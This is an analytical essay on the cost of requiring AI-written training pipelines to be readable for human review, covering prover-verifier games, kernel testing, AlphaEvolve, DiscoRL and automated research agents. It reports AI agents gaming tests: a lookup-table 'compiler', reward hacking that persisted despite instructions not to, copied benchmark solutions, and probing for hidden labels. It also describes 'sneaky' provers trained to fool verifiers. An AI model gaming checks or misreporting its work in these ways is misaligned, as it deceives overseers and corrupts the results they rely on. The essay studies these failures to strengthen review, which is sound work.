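Lorica reports that METR's estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR sees two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a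 single jump followed by a return to the old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress than a straight-line trend from 2023 on three of four measures. It attributed the change mainly to reasoning models, so it is better evidence that progress accelerated than that AI researchers caused the acceleration.

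When progress is faster, the legibility tax puts a company fewer months behind, but its models trail by exactly as much as before because each month contains more progress. In the table, a company with a multiplier of 2 is 1.9 months behind instead of 3.6. For the same reason, a review delay of fixed length sets a company back further. A two-week wait is equivalent to a multiplier of about 1.09 at the old pace, and 1.18 at 1.9 times that pace. A company that expects progress to keep accelerating should therefore worry more about shortening reviews than about small losses in performance.

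The formula gives a fixed delay, which is right if each readable pipeline is 10% less efficient than the best unreadable one of its generation. The delay would grow if the readability requirement ruled out a new improvement every cycle and the company never recovered the earlier ones. After four cycles, a multiplier of 1.1 would become 1.1^4, or about 1.46, and the delay at the old pace would be two months instead of half a month. A weaker successor might also write a worse pipeline for the next generation. A one-cycle experiment can't detect either effect, so at least some of the searches should continue for several generations.

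### A legibility tax in mathematics

One measured example of a "legibility tax" comes from mathematics problems rather than training code. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school word problems. At first they rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

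The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors judged solutions from the starting model reliably, but were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, which they called the prover, against a much smaller checker called the verifier. The two took turns:

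- The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- The prover received one of two roles for each problem. In the helpful role, it tried to write a correct solution that the verifier would accept. In the sneaky role, it tried to get a wrong one accepted.
- A new verifier then trained on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the ones that had fooled its predecessors, and the prover started again.

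In the version that worked best, any solution with a below-average verifier score received a reward of −1, even if its answer was right. The prover therefore couldn't succeed in the helpful role by writing correct but obscure solutions.

Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the prover had become much better at mathematics, but its helpful solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's. So this training preserved the legibility that the first method had destroyed. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

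*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover still solved 60% of problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved 80%. This 20-point loss is very large for such easy problems, since it doubles the share of wrong answers.

The verifier's size also mattered. Verifiers with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's compute gave similar results. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well but wrote solutions that were hard to read. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the compute, training became unstable, though Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause. Still, the result is a reason not to use a copy of the predecessor to judge whether people can read its pipelines. A weaker model would probably be a better stand-in for a human reader.

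### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by splitting the work in two. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a translator to rewrite each solution in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the final answer. A sneaky translator, which received the right answer so that it could avoid giving it, tried to make the verifier accept wrong answers.

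| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The test had 1,024 problems, so translation lowered the score by about one correct answer. The ordinary game lowered it by more than 30 points here, but this prover had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this handicap may have caused much of the loss. They also used small, old models, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as solver and translator.

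The translated solutions became shorter and more structured as training went on, but nobody tested whether people could check them. The experiment therefore shows that translation can preserve accuracy, but not how much it improves legibility. A company would need to know both before letting a predecessor model search freely for a training pipeline and rewrite it for human readers at the end.

The translator had to keep the solver's answer even when it was wrong, but it lost reward for making a wrong answer convincing, and that feature is worth copying. A good rewrite of the word-problem pipeline should likewise keep the line `answer in reply` and make it easy to see. If the rewriting agent quietly replaced the line with a proper check, the reviewers would approve a better pipeline but learn nothing about the one that produced the reported score. If it kept the line but described it as a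 test for correct answers, the reviewers would be worse off than before the rewrite.

### How far the mathematics results apply to pipelines

The 20-point loss probably overstates how much performance would be lost by requiring ordinary code to be readable. In the mathematics experiments, the model did its reasoning in the solution itself, so requiring readable solutions restricted how it could reason. A predecessor can reason without that restriction, trying many ideas that fail, and then write a readable pipeline. Much of what makes code hard to read, such as bad names and disorganized files, contributes nothing to the successor's performance.

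A translator can restate a solution to a word problem because a short valid argument for the answer exists. But there may be no short rule that picks the same ten million documents as a learned selector with a hundred million weights. If there isn't, rewriting the pipeline so that people can read it would mean replacing the selector with one that picks different documents, which might reduce performance.

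The mathematics experiments also needed thousands of problems with known answers to train the verifier to recognize correct solutions. No comparable collection of training pipelines with agreed verdicts exists, and a team building one would have to decide the correct verdict for every reward script in it.

The human tests also differed from pipeline review. Contractors judged whether a short solution was correct. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish this from explaining how the model reached its answer, which they did not test. A reviewer at the sign-off gate has to explain what thousands of lines do and why, and a pipeline has no single right answer to compare with. The experiments are good evidence that optimizing only for a score can destroy legibility and that weaker checkers can help preserve it, but they don't give companies a number they could use for their own pipelines.

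### Gains that disappear when someone reads the code

Even the three-arm experiment could greatly exaggerate the tax if the experimenters used the wrong score. The flawed version of the word-problem pipeline gained six points because its test also rewarded lists of numbers. If the best legible pipeline gained two points, the tax would appear to be four. But on a test that people wrote and scored themselves, the flawed pipeline might gain only one point. In that case, the other five points would not have been real improvement, and the legible pipeline would be ahead.

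Such false gains are common enough to affect the result. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) repeats the finding that agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on the longest tasks. Suppose an unconstrained predecessor completes 50 of 100 such tasks and a legible one completes 42. If 16% of the 50 successes involved cheating, only 42 were genuine, and the apparent performance gap disappears. This assumes that all 42 of the legible predecessor's successes were genuine, which a reader would have to check.

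*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to expose the problem. Agents could see tests of individual features, such as joining tables or grouping rows in a database. Hidden tests combined those features, as a real user would, and required nothing beyond the written specification. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed nearly all the visible tests under three search strategies, but scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. In an extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler instead produced 2,900 lines that looked up the test inputs in a table, which a person who opened the file would almost certainly have noticed.

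The gap was wider on bigger tasks. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points on some tasks over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. These line counts are for a reference solution, not the agent's code, and they explain only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. They therefore don't show that limiting code length would stop agents from gaming their tests. Because the gap was wider on bigger tasks, small trial tasks will contain fewer false gains than full-sized pipelines, and the exaggeration of the tax could grow with the size of the experiment.

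The failures ranged from features that worked alone but not together to deliberate exploits such as the lookup table. Either way, the visible score is too high, so the distinction doesn't matter for measuring how much the readability requirement reduces capability.

Telling the predecessor not to game its tests does not reliably prevent it from doing so. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces a 2025 METR test in which a model gamed a task in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 70% with the added instruction "Please do not reward hack", and it was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models game their tests less.

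Rogero also describes an audit by Cursor, which makes coding software. An AI auditor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of real software repairs, and judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. If the unconstrained arm can find the answers online and the legible arm has to explain where its ideas came from, much of the performance gap between them will come from differences in copying.

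The experimenters can remove most false gains by keeping the final tests on a system that the predecessor can't reach, and by having people write new tests for each comparison. Readers should also examine the best-scoring pipelines from every arm, including the legible ones, because a two-line exploit can satisfy every rule about style. When they find an exploit in a rewritten pipeline, the experimenters should train one successor before correcting it and another after. The drop in score between the two is a false gain, so the experimenters should count only the remaining loss as the legibility tax.

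An experiment could also understate the tax. Today's models learned to program from human code and usually write conventionally, so the code in the unconstrained arm may already be mostly readable. The mathematics model's solutions were also conventional at first, and became hard to follow only after several thousand steps of training that rewarded only correct answers. A predecessor trained for long enough on its successors' scores might develop habits that no human programmer shares, and giving them up could reduce performance much more. A company that measured a multiplier of 1.02 this year would therefore need to repeat the experiment with its next predecessor.

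## What readable code and algorithms have cost so far

Nobody seems to have run the three-arm experiment, so the evidence comes from studies of separate parts of the training pipeline. A few compare a readable version with an unreadable one. Most show only how much an optimized version gained over a plain one, and a better readable version might have gained just as much. In general, the capability loss from requiring readability is close to zero for formatting and highest for update rules that exist only as neural networks and for pipelines that change during the run. Learned data selectors, with a multiplier of up to about 2, belong toward the high end.

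### Formatting and names

A Python program does the same thing with or without blank lines and spaces around its operators, so this formatting doesn't affect the successor, but it does add tokens for AI agents to read and write. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how many. Ten models tried to fill a gap in each of about 1,300 pieces of code in four languages, once with normal formatting and once without any space, line break or indentation that the language didn't require.

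Removing the formatting cut input code tokens by 24.5% on average. In Python, the usual language for training code, it saved only 6.5%, because line breaks and indentation are part of Python's grammar. The largest drop in accuracy for any model in any language was 4.2 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. GPT-4o did better on unformatted Python, solving 71.5% of the problems, compared with 66.4% on formatted Python.

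The models mostly kept writing formatted code, so their output would have shrunk by only about 2.5%. Asking for unformatted code worked well with GPT-4o but badly with Gemini 1.5, whose C++ accuracy fell from 67.2% to 11.1% because it often wrote invalid code. Newer models would probably do better.

A company can keep its code formatted for people without making agents read the formatting, because a program can strip it before a model reads the code and restore it afterwards. Pan and colleagues built one that takes less than a tenth of a second per code sample. *Token Sugar* (2025) describes a similar approach, a shorthand for common code patterns that a program can turn back into the original code. The shorthand cut one example from 40 tokens to 23.

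The savings can also disappear in practice. *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026) found that an agent given code with narrower indentation wrote edits that no longer fitted the original files, until the researchers told it which indentation to use. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, compressed the output a coding agent received from its tools by 38.4%, but the bill rose by 6.8%. They found that compression could lead the agent to run extra searches and tests. Removing Python formatting from a pipeline of 300,000 tokens would save fewer than 20,000 tokens per reading, which seems too little to justify the effort.

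Clear structure may even reduce token use. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of codebases that behaved identically but differed in cleanliness. AI agents created three of the pairs by making a clean codebase messier, for example by duplicating logic and adding dead code, and the other three by tidying up a messy one. Claude Code then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It succeeded equally often on both, but on the cleaner code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

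Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness, and their results come from a single model. They did not test names separately from structure, so the disadvantage of descriptive names is unknown, though it is probably small.

### Program structure

*Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) introduced a language-model training codebase designed to be both legible and fast. Its speed is a useful test of whether organizing code for human readers makes it slower.

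Levanter refers to the dimensions of data tables by name instead of by position. Suppose a program holds 128 predictions as a table with one column and the 128 correct answers as a simple list. In ordinary code, subtracting one from the other subtracts every answer from every prediction, which gives 16,384 numbers instead of 128. The program then averages them into a single wrong figure without raising an error. Levanter's developers had each lost several days to this bug, according to Stanford CRFM's *Levanter 1.0 Release Announcement*. If both sides have a dimension named "batch", the program matches each prediction with its own answer. This kind of readability prevents mistakes as well as helping people find them.

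Engineers often judge training code by its model FLOP utilization, the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic that goes into calculations the model needs. Stanford CRFM compared Levanter with two faster rivals:

| Codebase | Model size | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levanter | 20 billion parameters | Google TPU v3 | 50.9% |
| MaxText | 22 billion | Google TPU v4 | 53.2–56.7% |
| MosaicML | Various | Nvidia A100 | Mostly 45–55% |

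Dividing MaxText's figures by Levanter's gives a multiplier of about 1.05 to 1.11. This would be the legibility tax if the two differed only in readability, but MaxText ran on a newer generation of chip. Stanford CRFM also attributes part of Levanter's shortfall against MosaicML's best results to MosaicML's faster method of calculating attention and its chips with more memory, neither of which requires less readable code. The real legibility tax could therefore be close to zero. Google's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* describes the Stanford team's later use of Levanter for its open Marin model, so the codebase was evidently fast enough for serious work.

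Levanter can be both readable and fast because compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for the hardware, do much of the optimization. Suppose three lines of readable code multiply two tables of numbers, add a constant to each result and set any negative results to zero. If the chip ran each line separately, it would write the whole table to memory after each step and read it back for the next. The compiler can combine the steps so that the chip writes each result to memory only once. This can save a lot of time, because moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic, and it leaves the source code unchanged.

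Compilers also do much of the work of splitting a model across many chips. In Levanter, about ten lines name the dimensions to split, and the XLA compiler determines what the chips must send each other. Otherwise, training code for large models can become very long. Cerebras' *Introducing gigaGPT* counts 639 lines in nanoGPT, a small training program, and 20,507 for a 20-billion-parameter model in Nvidia's Megatron framework. At 300 lines an hour, reading the first would take about two hours and the second about 68. Cerebras has an interest in this comparison because it sells hardware that it says makes the extra code unnecessary. Also, a company that had reviewed a shared framework would need to review it again only when it changed.

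### Low-level speed

Compilers miss some improvements, and AI systems have become very good at finding them. In Anthropic's speed test, the best model made a small training script about 52 times faster, while a skilled person made it 4 times faster.

Dividing 52 by 4 does not show that a company limited to human-style code would train 13 times more slowly, because the person had at most a day and a slow starting script inflates the multiple. Anthropic considers the comparison between models, and with a person on the same task, more informative than the 52 itself. It did not report how readable the fast scripts were. They might consist mostly of standard techniques that any specialist would recognize, in which case a legibility rule would slow training very little.

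*AlphaEvolve* (2025) gives a better idea of what such gains are worth in a real training run. It describes a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to edit a program repeatedly and an automatic score to choose which versions to keep. The researchers used it on a kernel in the code that trains Google's Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that does one heavy calculation on the chip. This one multiplies large tables by splitting them into blocks, and a separate rule sets the block size. The system found a rule that made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did.

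Total training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the kernel took up about a twentieth of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. If Google had rejected the new rule because people couldn't read it, the compute multiplier would have been about 1.01. Google would have had little reason to reject it, though, since the rule only chooses block sizes and doesn't change the underlying mathematics.

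The system also edited intermediate code that the XLA compiler had already optimized, which the compiler's designers meant for debugging, not for people to edit. One attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code around it 15% faster. These gains came from running a finished model, not training one, but they show that compilers miss some possible speedups. The team compared each edit with the original code on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. They could do this because they had the original code as a reference.

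The payments company Klarna reports a much larger gain in a customer testimonial published by Google Cloud. It says it used the system to double the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines, through "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". If no readable version could match those rewrites, the multiplier would be 2. But lack of time may be the only reason engineers wouldn't have tried them, since the system went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks.

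### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, so outsiders can look at the code behind each gain. Contestants train a language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed level of error as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 processors. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31x.

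At first the code became simpler as it became faster. According to a September 2024 description of the project, preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the code needed half as much training data as the original program and had 446 lines instead of 858.

Later gains came from adding more techniques. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contributors had added at least a dozen by July 2025, including low-precision arithmetic in one layer and attention windows that grow during training. The record then stood near three minutes. It later fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, but many of the new improvements had not yet appeared outside the project's code, so a newcomer could not look up in a paper why they worked.

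With Claude Code's help, METR sorted the records by how deep the idea behind each one was. Shallow changes, such as lowering one setting from 30 to 15, and moderate ones, such as increasing the batch size in three stages, together produced a speedup of about 21x. The deeper ideas multiplied that by 1.5. One shallow change gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a library for calculating attention efficiently. The library is sophisticated, but the training script only has to call it.

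A deep idea may need only a few clear lines of code, while merging several familiar steps into one hand-written kernel can produce code that few people can follow. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) restated records as pseudocode and paper-style descriptions, as hints for AI agents in 19 tasks, so the ideas can be explained readably even if the code is harder to follow. Nobody seems to have tested how well new readers understand each version of the script. All 77 versions have known training times, so such a test would be an easy way to find out whether speed and readability conflict.

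One record also revealed a risk of relying on compilers. An AI system called Station discovered that the compiled code was ignoring a setting named `window_size`, a problem people had missed for months. Anyone who read only the source code would have been confident in a wrong description of the program. Reviewers can guard against this by changing each important setting in a small run and checking that the result changes too.

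By March 2026, AI systems had shared credit for four records, none based on a deep idea. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger effort in a part of the contest where entrants may change little besides the optimizer, which decides how to adjust the weights after each step. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Their best result needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record, so a company that rejected everything the agents found would need only 2% more steps.

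These results may not apply to the largest models. METR points out that the techniques that matter for a model of 124 million parameters can be very different from those that matter above 100 billion. In July, METR (2026) added that agents might solve many textbook problems well without being able to improve highly optimized frontier algorithms. If so, current agents would help a leading company less, and the company would lose less capability under a legibility rule.

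The leaderboard for the training project nanochat requires readable code. A new record counts only if the code is clean, doesn't add much bulk and is not too "esoteric or hacky". The improvement must also work for models of different depths, which should exclude many tricks that work at only one depth. Running the same contest with and without these conditions would measure quite directly how much they reduce capability.

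### A scheduling rule that people can read

Optimizing low-level code changes only the speed of a calculation. Changing an algorithm can also change the decisions it makes, so a learned model might have a greater advantage over readable code there. Google had to choose between the two for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centers. Poor assignments waste capacity, because a machine with free memory but no free processor time can't take another job.

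The AlphaEvolve system wrote a rule that gives each available machine a score:

```
score = -(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favors the machine with the highest score. The values below are invented:

| Machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
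| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Machine B ranks last because the job would take half of its processor capacity but only a tenth of its memory, which could leave memory that no later job can use. Machine C ranks above A, so the rule also prefers machines with more room to spare. Someone who expected the rule to pack jobs as tightly as possible would notice this within minutes and could ask whether it was intended.

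The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of all computing resources across Google's data centers. The team chose it over deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would have made the decisions, because the readable rule performed better and was easier to understand, debug and predict. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the rule had been in use for more than a year.

This is one success that Google chose to publish, and a short formula suits the problem because the score depends on only two numbers. Choosing among millions of documents involves far more factors. Still, the result shows that people shouldn't assume a neural network will do better before anyone has searched seriously for a readable rule.

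A company can also build readability into the search. AlphaEvolve's users can have a language model grade each program for a quality such as simplicity, and add the grade to the scores used to select programs. The researchers often found that optimizing several scores improved results on the main one, perhaps because it kept a wider variety of programs in the search. They were describing scores in general, though, and a simplicity score might not help in the same way.

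### An update rule that is itself a neural network

In the word-problem pipeline, the training loop follows a rule that fits in one sentence: make replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Human researchers have traditionally designed such update rules and written them as equations. DiscoRL, developed by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), uses a neural network as the rule.

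The researchers gave this network random weights, so at first its updates didn't help agents learn. They then trained a large population of agents in different simulated environments, using the same network to update all of them. They measured how well the agents performed, calculated how to adjust the network so that agents would learn better, and repeated the process. The resulting update rule could then train new agents in environments that had not been used to discover it.

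A version of the DiscoRL rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked on two other collections of environments, and adding those collections to the discovery process made the rule stronger. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat the best existing rules on some benchmarks and was competitive on others. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) also describes it as matching or surpassing human-designed rules. Its advantage therefore ranges from roughly none to a clear lead, depending on the benchmark. All the benchmarks were games or simulated environments, so they don't show what a company training language models would lose by forbidding such a rule.

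Discovering the rule takes a lot of computation, but a company has to do it only once. *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a much smaller scale, estimates that the Atari version took about 34.2 billion steps of play to discover.

A reviewer would find a pipeline with this kind of rule much harder to check. Oh and colleagues published their code and the weights of the larger version, so anyone can run it. But a reviewer could no longer use simple arithmetic to work out whether training would make the reply "195 minutes" more likely. They could find out by running the network, but they wouldn't learn why, and the result might not hold for the next reply.

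DiscoRL agents make some predictions whose content nobody specified in advance, but experiments have partly revealed what they mean. The predictions tracked upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's later choices would be. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* asks whether DiscoRL's learning rule still works when an agent has a teammate that is also learning. With a written rule, researchers could start to answer such a question by studying the equation, but with DiscoRL they have to rely mainly on experiments.

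A readable rule may sometimes work as well as an unreadable one. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* analysed a learned rule and used the findings to write an ordinary formula, which achieved state-of-the-art results in the paper's tests. It is hard to say how often this would work. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods of discovering rules had hardly been compared before that study.

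### A pipeline that changes during the run

Reviewers can at least test DiscoRL's rule before training starts, because the rule is already finished. In November 2026, the company doubleAI announced an agent that redesigns a network while the network trains. The only evidence so far is the company's own account, *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026).

The agent reads the network's internal state and looks for something the network is failing to learn. It then changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. Often it writes a small program, which doubleAI calls a code layer, and inserts it into the network. Ordinary training continues around the new layer and adjusts how much the network relies on it.

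In one experiment, a network learned to carry out classical algorithms on problems of certain sizes but failed at the sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised accuracy at those sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the agent working on itself, and its accuracy on two mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%.

Taken at face value, the first result implies a compute multiplier above 2 on that task, since doubling the training didn't close the gap. But doubleAI chose the task because ordinary networks are known to be weak at it, so the result may not carry over to general ability. The comparison also used an ordinary network rather than the best readable design that people could have planned in advance. A fair comparison would also count the compute the agent used.

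People might be able to read each code layer, since it is a program, but DoubleAI describes many of them as "alien", including one that calculates and applies corrections to its own internal numbers in a single pass. Reading every layer would still not be enough to reproduce the result, because when the layers are added also matters. DoubleAI reports this from a comparison between layers the agent added during training and the same layers in place from the start. Reviewers who approved the finished layers and restarted the run with them might therefore get a different model.

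This conflicts with the sign-off gate. Before training, reviewers can read the starting code, the agent's instructions and the list of things it may change. The complete recipe for the successor exists only after the run, as a log of what the agent did. Some data selectors create a similar problem by choosing documents during training, but here the code and the objective can change too. A company that insisted on approving the whole pipeline before training would have to give up the method and any capability gains from it.

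### Research methods that people may not follow

AI agents could also discover training methods that remain fixed and fully documented but people can't understand. The closest test so far is an Anthropic study from April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the AI safety problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. People will face a similar problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings and code.

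The researchers scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

```
gap recovered = (method's score - weak model's score)
                / (score with correct labels - weak model's score)
```

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a new method that reaches 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. Because the agents had far more working time, the comparison reflects what a company can buy more than each side's ability.

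Wen and colleagues described several of the methods in detail:

| Method | Gap recovered | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Use patterns inside the strong model to decide which labels to trust, then try random changes to its weights and favor those that make its judgments confident and consistent |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimate when the weak model is likely to be wrong, and combine its labels with the strong model's own opinion |
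| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the strong model groups similar text |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Train first on the examples the weak model is most confident about, then on all of them |

The last method is simple enough to explain to almost anyone, yet it recovered about three times as much of the gap as the human-tuned methods. The most elaborate of the four recovered another 0.25 of the gap. That difference is roughly what a company would lose on this problem if it allowed only very simple methods. A legibility standard could be less strict, because specialists can understand the other methods too. Wen and colleagues say that all the agents' ideas remain understandable, although they call overlap density "alien". They also spent far less time understanding and checking the methods than they would have spent inventing them.

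Better results did not always require more complicated methods. The researchers tracked the length of the code, the length of a pseudocode version and a complexity rating by Claude. All three rose with performance early on, then stayed almost level while the agents kept improving.

The gains also did not carry over reliably to other tasks or to a larger model. The best method worked on mathematics and coding as well, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the range of chance. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's capabilities, so a better attempt might succeed. On this result, a company that rejected the method as too hard to follow would have lost no measurable performance.

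Reading the methods also mattered because some agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the coding problems, some ran the programs to see which ones worked instead of training a model to judge them.

In the study's early trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that could organize their own work. Wen and colleagues did not confirm this result at full scale, but it suggests that a legibility requirement should specify what the finished pipeline must look like and let the predecessor decide how to produce it.

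People may find later discoveries harder to understand. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter compares the future of science with chess, where players trust engines whose moves they can't fully explain. Carter thinks some loss of understanding may be unavoidable for AI systems to make breakthroughs, and proposes building systems to translate their findings for people. The comparison is only partly reassuring for training pipelines, because winning under fixed rules shows that a chess engine works, while a pipeline can score well through an error in its reward script.

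Wen and colleagues also expect that if companies reward agents only for results, the agents will produce methods that people struggle to verify. Science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest training the agents to be legible. Kirchner, who also worked on this study, had already done this with the mathematics prover, which made the prover less accurate.

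## Granting exceptions for parts people cannot read

Reviewers need a way to decide which opaque components may stay. A company that banned them all would give up some gains, including the faster kernels and better data selectors described above, but allowing any component with a good score would leave it with no legibility requirement.

### Four questions for the reviewer

1. How much does the component gain over the best readable alternative?
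2. What could it change in the successor?
3. Can the pipeline limit what goes into it and what comes out?
4. Is there a readable version to test it against?

The question about gains comes first because it takes the least work to answer and rules out many candidates. *KernelBenchX* (2026) found that 46.6% of correct AI-written kernels ran more slowly than ordinary code in PyTorch, the library that most training code uses. The share depended heavily on the chip, at 18% on Nvidia's A100 and 76% on its L20.

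The readable alternative should also be tested fairly. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models, and the best one's kernels at first seemed to run 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. But that comparison left off a standard PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication. With the setting on, and without the kernels that failed stricter tests, the figure fell to 0.88, so the kernels were slower than the code they were meant to replace. Newer agents should do better, since the tests took place in May and the models had no chance to revise their work.

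Reviewers should also ask for the gain on the whole pipeline, which can be much smaller than the gain on the part itself. Making the Gemini kernel 23% faster cut training time by only 1%. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) points out that earlier studies measured how good the kernels were, but not how much of a real model's running time they could affect.

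Limiting a component's output can partly make up for people being unable to read it. Suppose a company wants to add a neural network that grades how clearly the successor explains its answers to word problems. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the grade adds between 0 and 0.2 points, a wrong reply can never outscore a right one, whatever grades the network gives. The grades still affect which correct replies score highest, so they could reinforce any habit in the successor that is compatible with answering correctly.

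### Testing a fast kernel against a plain one

If a readable version exists, reviewers can read that and test the opaque one against it. Take softmax, a calculation that turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. The reference implementation is short:

```
def softmax_plain(scores):
    weights = exp(scores - max(scores))
    return weights / sum(weights)
```

Code written to run fast on a GPU, the type of chip that trains most models, can be far longer and much harder to follow than a plain version. The reviewers run both versions on the same inputs, using higher-precision numbers in the plain one so that its rounding errors are negligible.

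The inputs should include awkward sizes, which don't fill a whole number of blocks. GPUs process numbers in fixed blocks, so a list of three scores might leave one slot empty in a block of four. The kernel should fill that slot with minus infinity, which gets no share of the total. If it uses zero, the scores 1, 1 and 1 each get a proportion of 0.297 instead of 0.333. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a softmax kernel with this bug. The kernel passed all ten tests with regular sizes such as 256, but failed six of ten with awkward sizes such as 3.

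The values of the test inputs also matter. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, but GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged. The kernel passed because all the test inputs were between 0 and 1, and it appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang, Yu and colleagues now repeat each test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

Two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. Reviewers therefore choose a tolerance, the largest difference they will accept, before they see any results. The tolerance should depend on the operation and the number format. The softmax error above was 0.036, so a tolerance of 0.05 would have let it pass. According to Sarkar, tolerances in tests of AI-written kernels are typically 10 to 1,000 times looser than a kernel's measured error.

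With better inputs and tighter tolerances, Sarkar caught all nine faulty kernels that a simpler check had passed, and rejected none of 15 correct ones. Sarkar had planted the faults, copying mistakes language models are known to make, so the detection rate for real faults could be lower.

Finally, the reviewers train a small model with each version. Suppose five runs with the plain version, each from different random starting weights, end with a loss between 2.31 and 2.34. A run with the fast kernel that ends at 2.40 is cause for concern because it falls outside that range. These runs can reveal small errors that build up over many steps, which tests of single outputs may miss.

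### From tests to proofs

Tests are evidence only about inputs like the ones tested. If a kernel passes 1,000 random tests, its failure rate on similar inputs is probably below 0.3%. But a long training run might call the kernel 100 million times, so a kernel that passed every test could still produce nearly 300,000 wrong results. Random tests also have almost no chance of finding a fault that somebody hid behind a rare trigger, such as one particular sequence of numbers.

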